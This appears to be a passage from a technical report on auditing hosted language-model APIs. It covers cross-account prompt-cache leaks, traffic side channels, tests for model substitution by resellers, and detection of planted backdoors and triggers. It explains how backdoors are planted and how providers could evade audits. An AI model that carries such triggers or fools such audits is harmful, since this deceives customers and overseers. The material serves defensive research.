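Many services now report how many input tokens they read from the cache, because they charge less for those tokens. These counts are better evidence of caching than delays are. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the two-account test at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, measuring both delays and token counts. When one OpenAI account repeated its own prompts, the delays showed no significant difference (p = 0.13), but the token counts confirmed that the cache was working. On Groq, cache hits were slower on average than misses.

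Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly to the three providers, but accounts that sent the same requests through OpenRouter shared a cache at all three. Groq reported cached tokens for every cross-account request that Fahey checked, and OpenAI for 4.8% of them. OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests with its own credentials, so a provider that separates caches by organisation treats them all as one organisation. The sharing stopped when each OpenRouter customer supplied their own provider key.

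Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, reduced the test to four requests, using a long random prefix:

| Request | Tokens from the cache if the accounts share it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Account A sends the prefix | 0 | 0 |
| Account B sends the same prefix | 1,408 | 0 |
| Account A sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Account B sends a different prefix | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 1,408 comes from their tests with OpenAI models. The third request matters because a zero for account B could also mean that the provider never stored the prefix. If account A's repeat also returns zero, the result is inconclusive.

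All five open-source gateways that the researchers ran with a shared provider key exposed one customer's cache to another customer. Of 28 heavily used model names on OpenRouter from one week in the summer of 2026, twelve allowed cache reads between accounts on at least one route, one did not on the route tested, eleven gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested.

Gu and colleagues could not extract an unknown prompt word by word, partly because each wrong guess enters the cache and spoils later measurements. Sun and colleagues later managed it once, under favourable conditions. On one relay, they used 258 requests, including controls, to recover eight consecutive words that they had planted, choosing each from four candidates. With 2,048 candidates for each word, the same method would need 98,370 requests, so the leak is still far more useful for confirming a suspected text than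 for discovering an unknown one.

### What each platform isolates

The main cloud platforms document where they separate caches:

| Service | Boundary of the cache | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS account | 5 minutes or 1 hour for most Claude models; at least 30 minutes for GPT-5.6 and later |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Azure subscription | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, and never more than an hour after the last use |
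| Gemini on Google Cloud | Project | 24 hours |

AWS's *Prompt caching* gives the boundary for Bedrock, and AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* gives the lifetimes. Sun and colleagues describe the boundary for Claude on Bedrock and Google Cloud as the organisation, whereas Anthropic's own service separates workspaces within an organisation. "Organisation" may mean the AWS account here, but a company that uses several AWS accounts to keep departments apart should test whether those accounts share a cache.

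The Azure row describes the in-memory cache in Microsoft's *Prompt caching*, which also mentions a longer retention option. The project boundary and 24-hour limit for Google come from Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* and apply to data held in memory. The newer *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a second, durable cache, which is also on by default for supported models. The older page's limits may not apply to this cache. In Sun and colleagues' tests of Gemini's automatic caching, no valid result showed one customer's request reading another customer's cache.

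On Hugging Face, who might share a cache depends on the product. Inference Providers is a router like OpenRouter, so it again matters whose credentials reach the partner company. Fahey's results suggest that customers who supply their own provider key are safer, but Fahey did not test Hugging Face. On a dedicated Inference Endpoint, the main concern is sharing among the customer's own users. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found that three common open-source programs for running models, vLLM, SGLang and LMCache, identify cached text by its tokens alone, without recording who sent it. vLLM's optional `cache_salt` setting can keep users' entries apart.

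Giving each user a separate cache costs more than it once did, because a coding agent sends the same thousands of tokens of instructions before every user's request. Gu and colleagues had expected per-user caches to keep most of the benefit of caching, since different users' prompts seldom shared a long opening. For coding-agent traffic, Sun and colleagues estimated that full separation would make input cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as with a shared cache. Sharing only the public instructions and separating everything after them would add just 1.7% to 2.5%. Platforms could instead delay cache hits until they look like misses, but as *Mirage* (2026) points out, hiding hits completely means making every one as slow as the slowest misses, so customers would lose the speed that caching provides.

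### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Separate caches do not protect against someone who watches the network. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a method for inferring a conversation's topic without decrypting it. Microsoft says that an internet provider, a government with access to one, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could use it.

The method works because encryption hides the contents of a message but not its length. An encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. When a platform streams a reply a token at a time, the packet sizes follow the lengths of the tokens, and the intervals between packets show how quickly the model produced them. A reply about the legality of money laundering tends to have a different pattern of sizes and intervals from one about rainbows.

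McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models in the full *Whisper Leak* study. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions once each. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the encrypted packets, keeping 20 of the 100 versions for the final test.

They measure accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision (the share of flags that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of money-laundering conversations caught). Flagging more conversations raises recall but usually lowers precision. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on this nearly balanced data.

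The best classifier scored above 90% on 21 of the 28 models. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 models exceeded 98%, but their results table shows only 12. Mistral Large was the most exposed, at 100.0% after rounding, and Amazon's Nova Lite was the least, at 71.2%. Packet sizes usually revealed much more than timing.

### False alarms when the topic is rare

These scores come from data in which almost half the conversations were about money laundering. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of such conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 conversations of each kind, it would flag 9,000 correctly and 100 wrongly, for a precision of 98.9%. But if an internet provider carries 100 conversations about money laundering and a million about other things, the same classifier would flag 90 correctly and 10,000 wrongly, for a precision of 0.9%.

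McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about the topic. For 17 models, they report 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall, which means an observer would miss most conversations about the topic, but every conversation flagged would be about it.

That 100% is less certain than it looks. For four models, the projected precision falls to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce. Each test set probably contained about that many, since 2,340 is a fifth of the 11,716 comparison questions. Even with no false alarms among 2,340 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 0.13% (95% upper bound). At that rate, the internet provider's million conversations would produce about 1,280 false alarms beside 20 correct ones at 20% recall, a precision of only 1.5%. The researchers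 advise reading these projections conservatively. The study is strong evidence that packet patterns reveal a topic, but weaker evidence that someone could monitor a whole country's traffic with few false alarms.

### Padding, batching and false packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | How it works | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece of the reply | 97.5% | 92.9% |
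| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Adds false packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The padding result comes from live traffic on Azure. For batching and packet injection, the researchers altered recorded OpenAI traffic to simulate the defence. Batching worked much better on most other models they tried. Packet injection reduced the size-based score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it typically doubled or tripled traffic.

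A drop of four or five points in AUPRC can matter a great deal for rare topics. Without any of these added defences, GPT-4.1 nano on OpenAI's service had an AUPRC of 97.1% and a projected precision of 100% at 10% recall, while GPT-4o mini on Azure had an AUPRC of 93.4% and a projected precision of 2.3% at the same recall. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current attack methods, though better classifiers could bring it back.

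The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had deployed fixes by August. Mistral followed in September, and Microsoft did so in October for the models it hosts on Azure. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. The scores for all 28 models predate these fixes, so they don't describe the current services.

### What a customer can test

An ordinary customer can run the four-request cache test with two accounts of its own. In Bedrock's Converse format, the `cacheReadInputTokens` field gives the number of tokens read from the cache. The prefix must meet the model's minimum length for caching, which on Bedrock ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens. AWS warns that repeating an identical prompt does not guarantee a hit, so the customer should repeat the test with several new prefixes. If a service doesn't report token counts, the customer can measure response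 delays instead, which takes several hundred requests or more.

The two accounts should be on opposite sides of the boundary being tested, for example in two different Azure subscriptions or Google projects. Customers of a router need two accounts at the router, because a test through the provider's own service would miss the sharing that Fahey found. Random prefixes also keep the test within the customer's own data. Sending guesses at another company's real prompts could reveal what that company is doing, which raises the question of permission.

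A company that serves many clients through one platform account has to test its own application too. The platform treats all those clients as a single customer, so they may share a cache even if the platform separates accounts perfectly. The supplier of machine parts could check this by logging in to its assistant as two clients and comparing the cached-token counts in its own logs. If the counts show sharing, the supplier has to find out whether clients can see the counts or measure the delays.

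Customers can also record the packet sizes and times of their own encrypted traffic with a packet-capture program such as tcpdump. Comparing these with the decrypted reply shows whether the platform sends one token at a time and whether it adds padding of random length. Repeating the full classifier experiment would take about 21,700 requests per model. It would show how well the classifier can identify one topic in the customer's own recordings, but not how many false alarms an observer would get from other customers' traffic.

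## Model identity: testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

If an endpoint advertises GPT-5 but serves a smaller model, a security scan measures the smaller model's refusals and leaks, and the tester wrongly attributes them to GPT-5. The model name in the response doesn't prove which model answered, because whoever runs the endpoint can write anything in that field.

Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models 500 times each who they were. The models could name their family and developer, but they answered direct questions about their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a model that it was Meta's Llama made its answers about its identity much less accurate. Testers therefore compare an endpoint's behaviour with that of a trusted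 copy of the model.

### An audit of three resellers

Zhang and colleagues, who found 17 shadow APIs in the code of 187 research papers, also tested whether such resellers serve the models they sell. If they don't, a good deal of published research could be affected, since 116 of the 187 papers had passed peer review and the most popular reseller appeared in work with more than 5,900 citations. Four of the 17 services have since closed.

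Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models through each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all, and sent the same prompts to the official services. The largest differences involved Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.8% of the medical exam questions in MedQA correctly through Google but only about 37% through each reseller. On a test of legal reasoning, its score was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers. Other endpoints scored much closer to the official services. One reseller's models scored an average of only 2.6 points lower on mathematics and science questions.

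In the safety tests, the researchers sent harmful requests disguised in various ways, and a judge gave higher scores to more harmful replies. Replies through resellers scored lower than those through the official endpoints in some tests and higher in others. For an attack that reverses the characters of a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher who tested only a reseller would have underestimated the risk of the official model. For requests in a text encoding called Base64, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller. The reseller's score is twice as high, but both scores are so close to zero that the increase is weak evidence of a real difference.

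The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. It matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official ones. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one reseller's "GPT-4o mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B.

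### Different behaviour, substitution and intent

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three claims. A difference in accuracy or safety shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service, but not why. They report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they call this support, not proof. If an endpoint is sold under one model's name but has another's fingerprint, they call it a "deceptive model claim", though they say this term does not establish what the operator intended.

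The study's most dramatic result was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accuracy on the medical test more than halved. Its fingerprint was correct at all three resellers, so the drop is not evidence that they substituted another model. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money.

LLMmap matched two endpoints labelled GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, but they scored only 2 to 8 points below GPT-5 on a competition-level mathematics test. A 9-billion-parameter model is unlikely to come that close. LLMmap may have detected a real difference but named the wrong substitute, because it can only choose from the models in its database.

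Not all the mismatches look like cost-cutting. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Careless routing could explain these just as well as deceit. A higher price also didn't guarantee the advertised model. One reseller charged about seven times the official rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its endpoint had the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers found no link between price and lost accuracy across the 24 endpoints, although a sample that small can't rule one out.

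### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of model identity. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The method requires no database of other models.

Their test measures how similar the replies are within each set and between the two sets. For the version that worked best, the similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The result is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

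MMD = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and an animal. The trusted copy replies "red fox", "red fox" and "red cat", and the endpoint replies "blue dog", "blue dog" and "blue cat". Within each set, the three pairs share two words, one word and one word, an average of 1.33. Of the nine pairs that combine a reply from each set, only the two cats share a word, so the average between the sets is 0.11:

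MMD = 1.33 + 1.33 − 2 × 0.11 = 2.44

To find out whether 2.44 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the six replies into two new groups and calculates the MMD again. Swapping the two cats, for example, lowers it to 0.22. There are ten ways to divide six replies into two groups of three, and the original division gives the highest value, so p = 1/10. With only three replies in each group, even a perfect separation can't reach the usual 5% significance level, so a real test needs many more replies.

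Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with ten replies each. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration in about three out of four attempts. The alterations included watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing time.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. At a 5% significance level, chance would produce one or two such results if all 31 endpoints served Meta's weights correctly. Some of the 11 differed more from Meta's weights than a different model would have. But a wrongly implemented temperature setting can also change the distribution of outputs, so the result doesn't show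 that any provider had swapped the model.

### Ranking one reply among a hundred

Sending the same prompt ten times could reveal the test to a dishonest provider. The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sends each prompt only once. In exchange, the tester must run a copy of the model and be able to read its token probabilities, so the test works only for models with published weights. It has five steps:

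1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint, once each.
2. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with the trusted copy.
3. Score all the replies with the trusted copy. Each token has a rank, which is 1 if the copy considered it the most probable next token, 2 if it came second, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
4. For each prompt, find the position of the endpoint's score among the 100 scores of the trusted copy.
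5. Check whether the 100 positions are evenly spread.

If the endpoint runs the same model, each of its replies is equally likely to land anywhere among the trusted copy's replies, so about ten of the 100 positions should fall in each tenth of the range. A substitute that often picks tokens to which the trusted copy assigns low probability will have too many positions near the top. The Cramér-von Mises test measures how unevenly the positions are spread.

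Zhu and colleagues simulated endpoints that sent from 0% to 100% of their requests to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over these fractions. For models quantized to 4 bits, the averages ranged from 39% to 64%. For two of the three 8-bit models, the average was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The test detected a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules much more often, with averages of 86% to 90%.

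The researchers also ran their test on commercial providers. It rejected Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% when they ran the same model on a different graphics processor. A version of Gao and colleagues' test rejected Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, but only because the service omitted the space at the start of each reply. When the researchers put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

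### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Customers of GPT or Claude can't run a trusted copy, but they can query the official service. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses questions about obscure numerical facts, such as the boiling point of an uncommon chemical. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and if a fact is too obscure, a model's answer changes each time. The useful questions are those to which the official model always gives the same answer and other models often give a different one. The answer needn't be correct, since a mistake that only one model consistently makes is an excellent way to identify it.

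The official model generates the questions, and the tester keeps those with stable answers. The tester then asks them all again to measure how often the official model contradicts itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept 224 questions, and the model contradicted itself on about three of them (1.3%). Three contradictions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the method uses the 99% upper confidence bound, about 4.4%. At that rate, 16 or more mismatches in 224 questions would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the method would flag an endpoint with 16 or more.

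Fang and colleagues tested KBF on every pairing of 16 commercial models. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price range, and raised no false alarms on 16 endpoints that served the model they named. With only 16 controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17% (95% upper bound). KBF also raised no false alarms on a second set of 28 such endpoints in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive model to audit, at about $0.67 per audit, not counting the preparation of the questions.

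In a field test of six resale platforms, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, although two of the seven were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models. Across seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the researchers flagged the cheaper option on five platforms and the more expensive option on only one.

### Random strings

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that prompts an endpoint for random numbers or short random strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. One might produce 7 too often, for example, while another rarely repeats a digit. The tester collects outputs from the official model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to tell the models apart. The classifier needs only the text of each reply.

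Before contacting the suspect endpoint, IRIS uses a small trial on known models to calculate how many requests the audit needs. The researchers tested it on 17 commercial and open models, mixing real replies to imitate endpoints that sent 30% of their requests to a substitute. With 80 requests per audit, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time and raised false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These figures cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54 as known hard cases, many of them pairs of closely related models.

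The table compares the four tests. The error rates come from different experiments, so they do not rank the methods.

| Test | What the tester needs | Sent to the suspect endpoint | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Replies from a trusted copy | 250 requests | 77.4% median power at a 5% false-alarm rate |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A private copy with token probabilities | 100 requests | Finds many 4-bit versions, few 8-bit ones; 6% to 9% false alarms across processors |
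| KBF | Text from a trusted endpoint | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request | 155 of 155 substitutions found; no false alarms in 16 |
| IRIS | Text from a trusted endpoint and likely substitutes | 80 requests in the 30% test | 85% detected; 1.7% false alarms |

### How often honest endpoints fail

Fang and colleagues ran the competing methods on their own 16 honest endpoints and found more false alarms than the table suggests. IRIS wrongly flagged four, LLMmap five and Model Equality Testing one. When they gave honest endpoints different system prompts and temperatures, Model Equality Testing flagged 29 of 30, while KBF flagged none. Fang and colleagues developed KBF and had to adapt the other methods to the task, so the other methods might do better in a neutral comparison. Still, the result shows that if an application has a hidden system prompt, a tester who compares it to a bare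 official endpoint may mistake the prompt's effect for a different model.

The disagreement about LLMmap's false alarm rate affects how to interpret the reseller audit. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled test, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time, which would produce less than one false alarm on average among the audit's 24 endpoints. Fang and colleagues' rate of 5 in 16 would produce seven or eight, making the 11 mismatches much weaker evidence. But LLMmap correctly identified all eight official endpoints in the audit, which would happen only about 5% of the time at the higher rate. Most of the 11 endpoints therefore probably did differ from the official services, whatever the reason.

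### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to notice than sending all of them. A router that switches between hosts during a scan can create a similar mixture without anyone being dishonest. If 5% of requests go to the wrong model, a garak probe that sends 1,280 requests would get about 64 replies from it, which could change the measured attack success rate by up to five percentage points.

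The tester needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of receiving at least one reply from the substitute, by the formula for at least one event in *n* tries. However, the tester may not recognise that reply. If IRIS's classifier flags half of the substitute's replies as suspicious, those replies make up only 2.5% of all replies, and the tester needs 119 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

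Even that would prove nothing if the official model sometimes produces suspicious replies too. If 1% of its replies look suspicious, an honest endpoint has a 70% chance of producing at least one in 119 requests. The tester has to show that there are more suspicious replies than the official model would produce. With a fraction *f* of requests going to the substitute, the expected rate is:

suspicious rate = (1 − f) × 1% + f × 50%

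If *f* = 5%, the expected share of suspicious replies is 3.45%, compared with 1% for an endpoint that serves only the model it names. To detect this difference 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the tester needs about 380 requests and should flag the endpoint if eight or more replies look suspicious. The tester can also estimate *f* by solving the equation for it. If 13 of the 380 replies look suspicious, the estimate is (3.42% − 1%) / (50% − 1%), or 4.9%.

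Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that about 64 requests are enough for a typical pair of commercial models when an endpoint uses the wrong model for 5% of requests. But they measured an easier task, which was to rank a batch of 64 replies from a mixed endpoint as more suspicious than a batch from an endpoint serving only the official model. The ranking was correct in 95% of comparisons. Their proof of how the number of requests grows as the substituted fraction shrinks is more useful for planning. Halving the fraction roughly doubles the number of requests if the official model almost never produces suspicious replies, and quadruples it if the two models are hard to tell apart.

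KBF can miss substitution even when it affects a much larger fraction of requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF reached a 95% detection rate only when at least 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of similar quality, the range was 22% to 55%. An endpoint that diverted 5% of its requests would probably pass.

### What counts as the same model

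All four tests need a trusted reference. For a closed model, that is usually the maker's own endpoint, and nobody outside the company can check which model that endpoint serves. Comparing its current replies with replies saved a month earlier could show that the service has changed, but not that it ever ran the advertised model.

Legitimate model updates look much like substitution. Fang and colleagues retested 11 official endpoints after 179 days and found that GLM-5's mismatch rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. A reseller that faithfully passed requests on to GLM-5 would therefore have failed a comparison with the old answers. Testers should query the reference and suspect endpoints at about the same time.

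Even without updates, companies that host the same open model run it in different ways. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared one model across several hosts on OpenRouter, IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts. They attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level code that runs the calculations. KBF flagged none of nine quantized versions of two models. Fang and colleagues consider this a strength, because they aim to catch a different model, not a slightly less precise version of the same one. But quantization can affect safety, and a customer who has already tested the full-precision model may want to know about it, so customers have to decide which differences matter before choosing a test.

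A provider may also recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that looks for known test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. Requests for random strings are easy to spot. KBF's questions are less conspicuous, and the tester can have another model reword them. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, but they have not tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. A provider could also train the substitute to imitate the genuine model's fingerprint. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite GhostPrint, a study that fine-tuned a weaker model to do this.

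Log-probabilities would make the comparison stronger, but not every endpoint returns them. Cai and colleagues found that Amazon Bedrock returned none in March 2025. An endpoint can also change after it passes. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few checks every day or every few thousand requests. They also recommend treating a pass as a lack of evidence for substitution, not proof that the model is genuine.

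### Hardware attestation

Cai and colleagues suggest that hardware could prove which model a server has loaded. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the server's owner can't secretly read or alter. When software starts inside it, the chip calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes, and signs the hash with a built-in key to produce an attestation. If the hash also covers the model's weights, a customer can compare it with the expected value to check the model without having to infer its identity from the replies.

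The platform has to do much more for this than for a black-box test:

- It needs processors that support attestation, and it has to run the model inside the protected area.
- Someone the customer trusts has to publish the expected hash. For a closed model, the maker could do this without releasing the weights.
- The attestation has to be tied to the customer's encrypted connection. Otherwise, a reseller could show a valid attestation from one server and send the requests to another.
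- Each software update needs a new published hash, or honest maintenance will look like tampering.

Cai and colleagues note that this approach slows models down less than cryptographic proofs of each calculation, which still require a great deal of computation for large models. The main weakness of this approach is that providers must adopt it, and a reseller that profits from substituting models has no reason to.

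*IMMACULATE* (2026) would reduce the overhead of verification by checking only a random sample of requests. The server repeats the sampled calculations at full precision inside a protected area, and the auditor measures how far the results differ from the originals. The design is meant to detect both quantization and substitution of a smaller model, but it still needs the provider's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a method that examines only output visible to users. A trusted auditor uses secret verification material to check the reasoning summaries that some services display.

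Attestation would show whether a server had loaded a particular set of weights, but not whether those weights are safe, because a model with a hidden fault also has a valid hash.

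## Hidden backdoors: a fault that outside queries cannot exclude

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a trigger known to whoever planted it. The trigger may be a word, phrase, topic or writing style, and the model behaves normally on all other inputs. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want.

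*Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes how a backdoor could reach customers of a hosted service. An attacker trains a backdoored model that is good at something useful, such as a particular language, and offers it only through an API so that nobody can inspect the weights. If the supplier of machine parts built its assistant on such a model, anyone who knew the trigger could put it in a delivery note. The supplier's 40 test notes would almost certainly not contain the trigger.

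### The size of the search

If the trigger is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers. At 1,000 requests a minute, trying them all would take about 1.9 million years.

Sending ordinary prompts does little to rule out a backdoor. If a million of them produce no failure, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about three failures per million prompts of that kind. But an attacker who knows the trigger can make the model fail on every request.

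The search is much easier if approximate triggers also work. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to print a hostile sentence when a prompt contained a five-token string, then tested them with random selections of those tokens. One token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. If one token of the three-token trigger were enough, the tester could try the whole vocabulary in 100 minutes, but if two were needed in the right order, trying every ordered pair would take 19 years.

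*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's position in the prompt makes almost no difference, so the tester may not need to vary it. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Clues about the behaviour that the trigger sets off, called the target, can help even more, because the tester can then search for that behaviour instead of the trigger.

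### Backdoors that queries provably can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant a backdoor that outside queries cannot feasibly find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few insignificant digits of any application so that the classifier approves it. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on real applications and find nothing wrong.

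The method relies on digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The company builds a check into the classifier that changes its decision only if small details of the input form a valid signature. To find the backdoor by querying, the bank would have to forge a signature.

The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as most internet security does, and that the tester has realistic computing power. Under these conditions, even a tester who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one can't find any input on which they differ. Seeing examples of working backdoored inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

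This result covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the weights and training data, but only for two simpler kinds of model: those trained on random Fourier features, and random networks with one hidden layer. Neither proof shows that a chatbot on the market contains such a backdoor.

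An easier option for the operator of a hosted endpoint is to put the signature check in ordinary server code in front of the model. A customer who can only send queries couldn't distinguish this from a backdoor in the weights.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors planted only through poisoned training data are weaker, because the model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. An attacker can't prevent this by choosing a harder rule, since any rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

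Kaneko's defender has the weights and a supply of known triggers, but a customer of a hosted model normally has neither. The proof also doesn't cover systems that hand the check to an outside component, or detecting whether a backdoor exists.

### What Microsoft's scanner reads

Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a scanner at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target. It works in four steps:

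1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. Backdoored models often respond with memorised examples from the poisoned data, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its reply moves away from the normal one.
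4. It takes the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the replies enough. For insecure code, the candidate has to at least double the share of vulnerable programs.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that printed a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (95% upper bound).

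The third step needs the model files because it reads attention weights, the internal values that determine how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. It also uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which hosted endpoints don't return. The first step is also difficult through a chat endpoint, which normally adds the opening markers itself and requires a message after them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that the scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API.

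Having the model's files doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's assumption about memorised examples on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, not a fixed string. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. In *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers about 800 backdoored models, no method reliably exposed every backdoor, even for a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for. In August 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues reported that they could use a model's internals to identify the topic that triggered a known behaviour in toy examples, but not in more realistic ones.

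A public contest gave a similar result. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged people to find the triggers in three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and in a small warm-up model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that contestants had the weights as well as interfaces for chatting and for reading activations. It describes a first attempt that sent large numbers of varied prompts and made no progress. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes solving some of the models with white-box methods after prompting had failed.

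In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports from the organisers' update that about 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved one of the three large models, but nobody fully solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but merely mentioning pi often set off the backdoor, so a person could find it by chance. The trigger for the large model that three people solved was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and few testers would think to send one.

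### Detection through the endpoint

Some methods can find backdoors through queries if the backdoor meets certain conditions. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, feed each reply back to the model as the next prompt. Like Microsoft's first step, this relies on the model drifting towards the data that planted the backdoor. They tested six models with 20 ordinary opening prompts and up to ten steps each. The method found backdoors in five of the models, although only 19.2% of the opening prompts led to a backdoor.

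If every opening independently had a 19.2% chance of revealing a backdoor, 20 openings would miss a backdoored model only 1.4% of the time. But no opening revealed a backdoor in the sixth model, so the average hides large differences between models. The test was also fairly easy, because each model had backdoors from eleven categories that printed explicit malicious strings. A single backdoor that subtly changed a recommendation would be harder to trigger and recognise.

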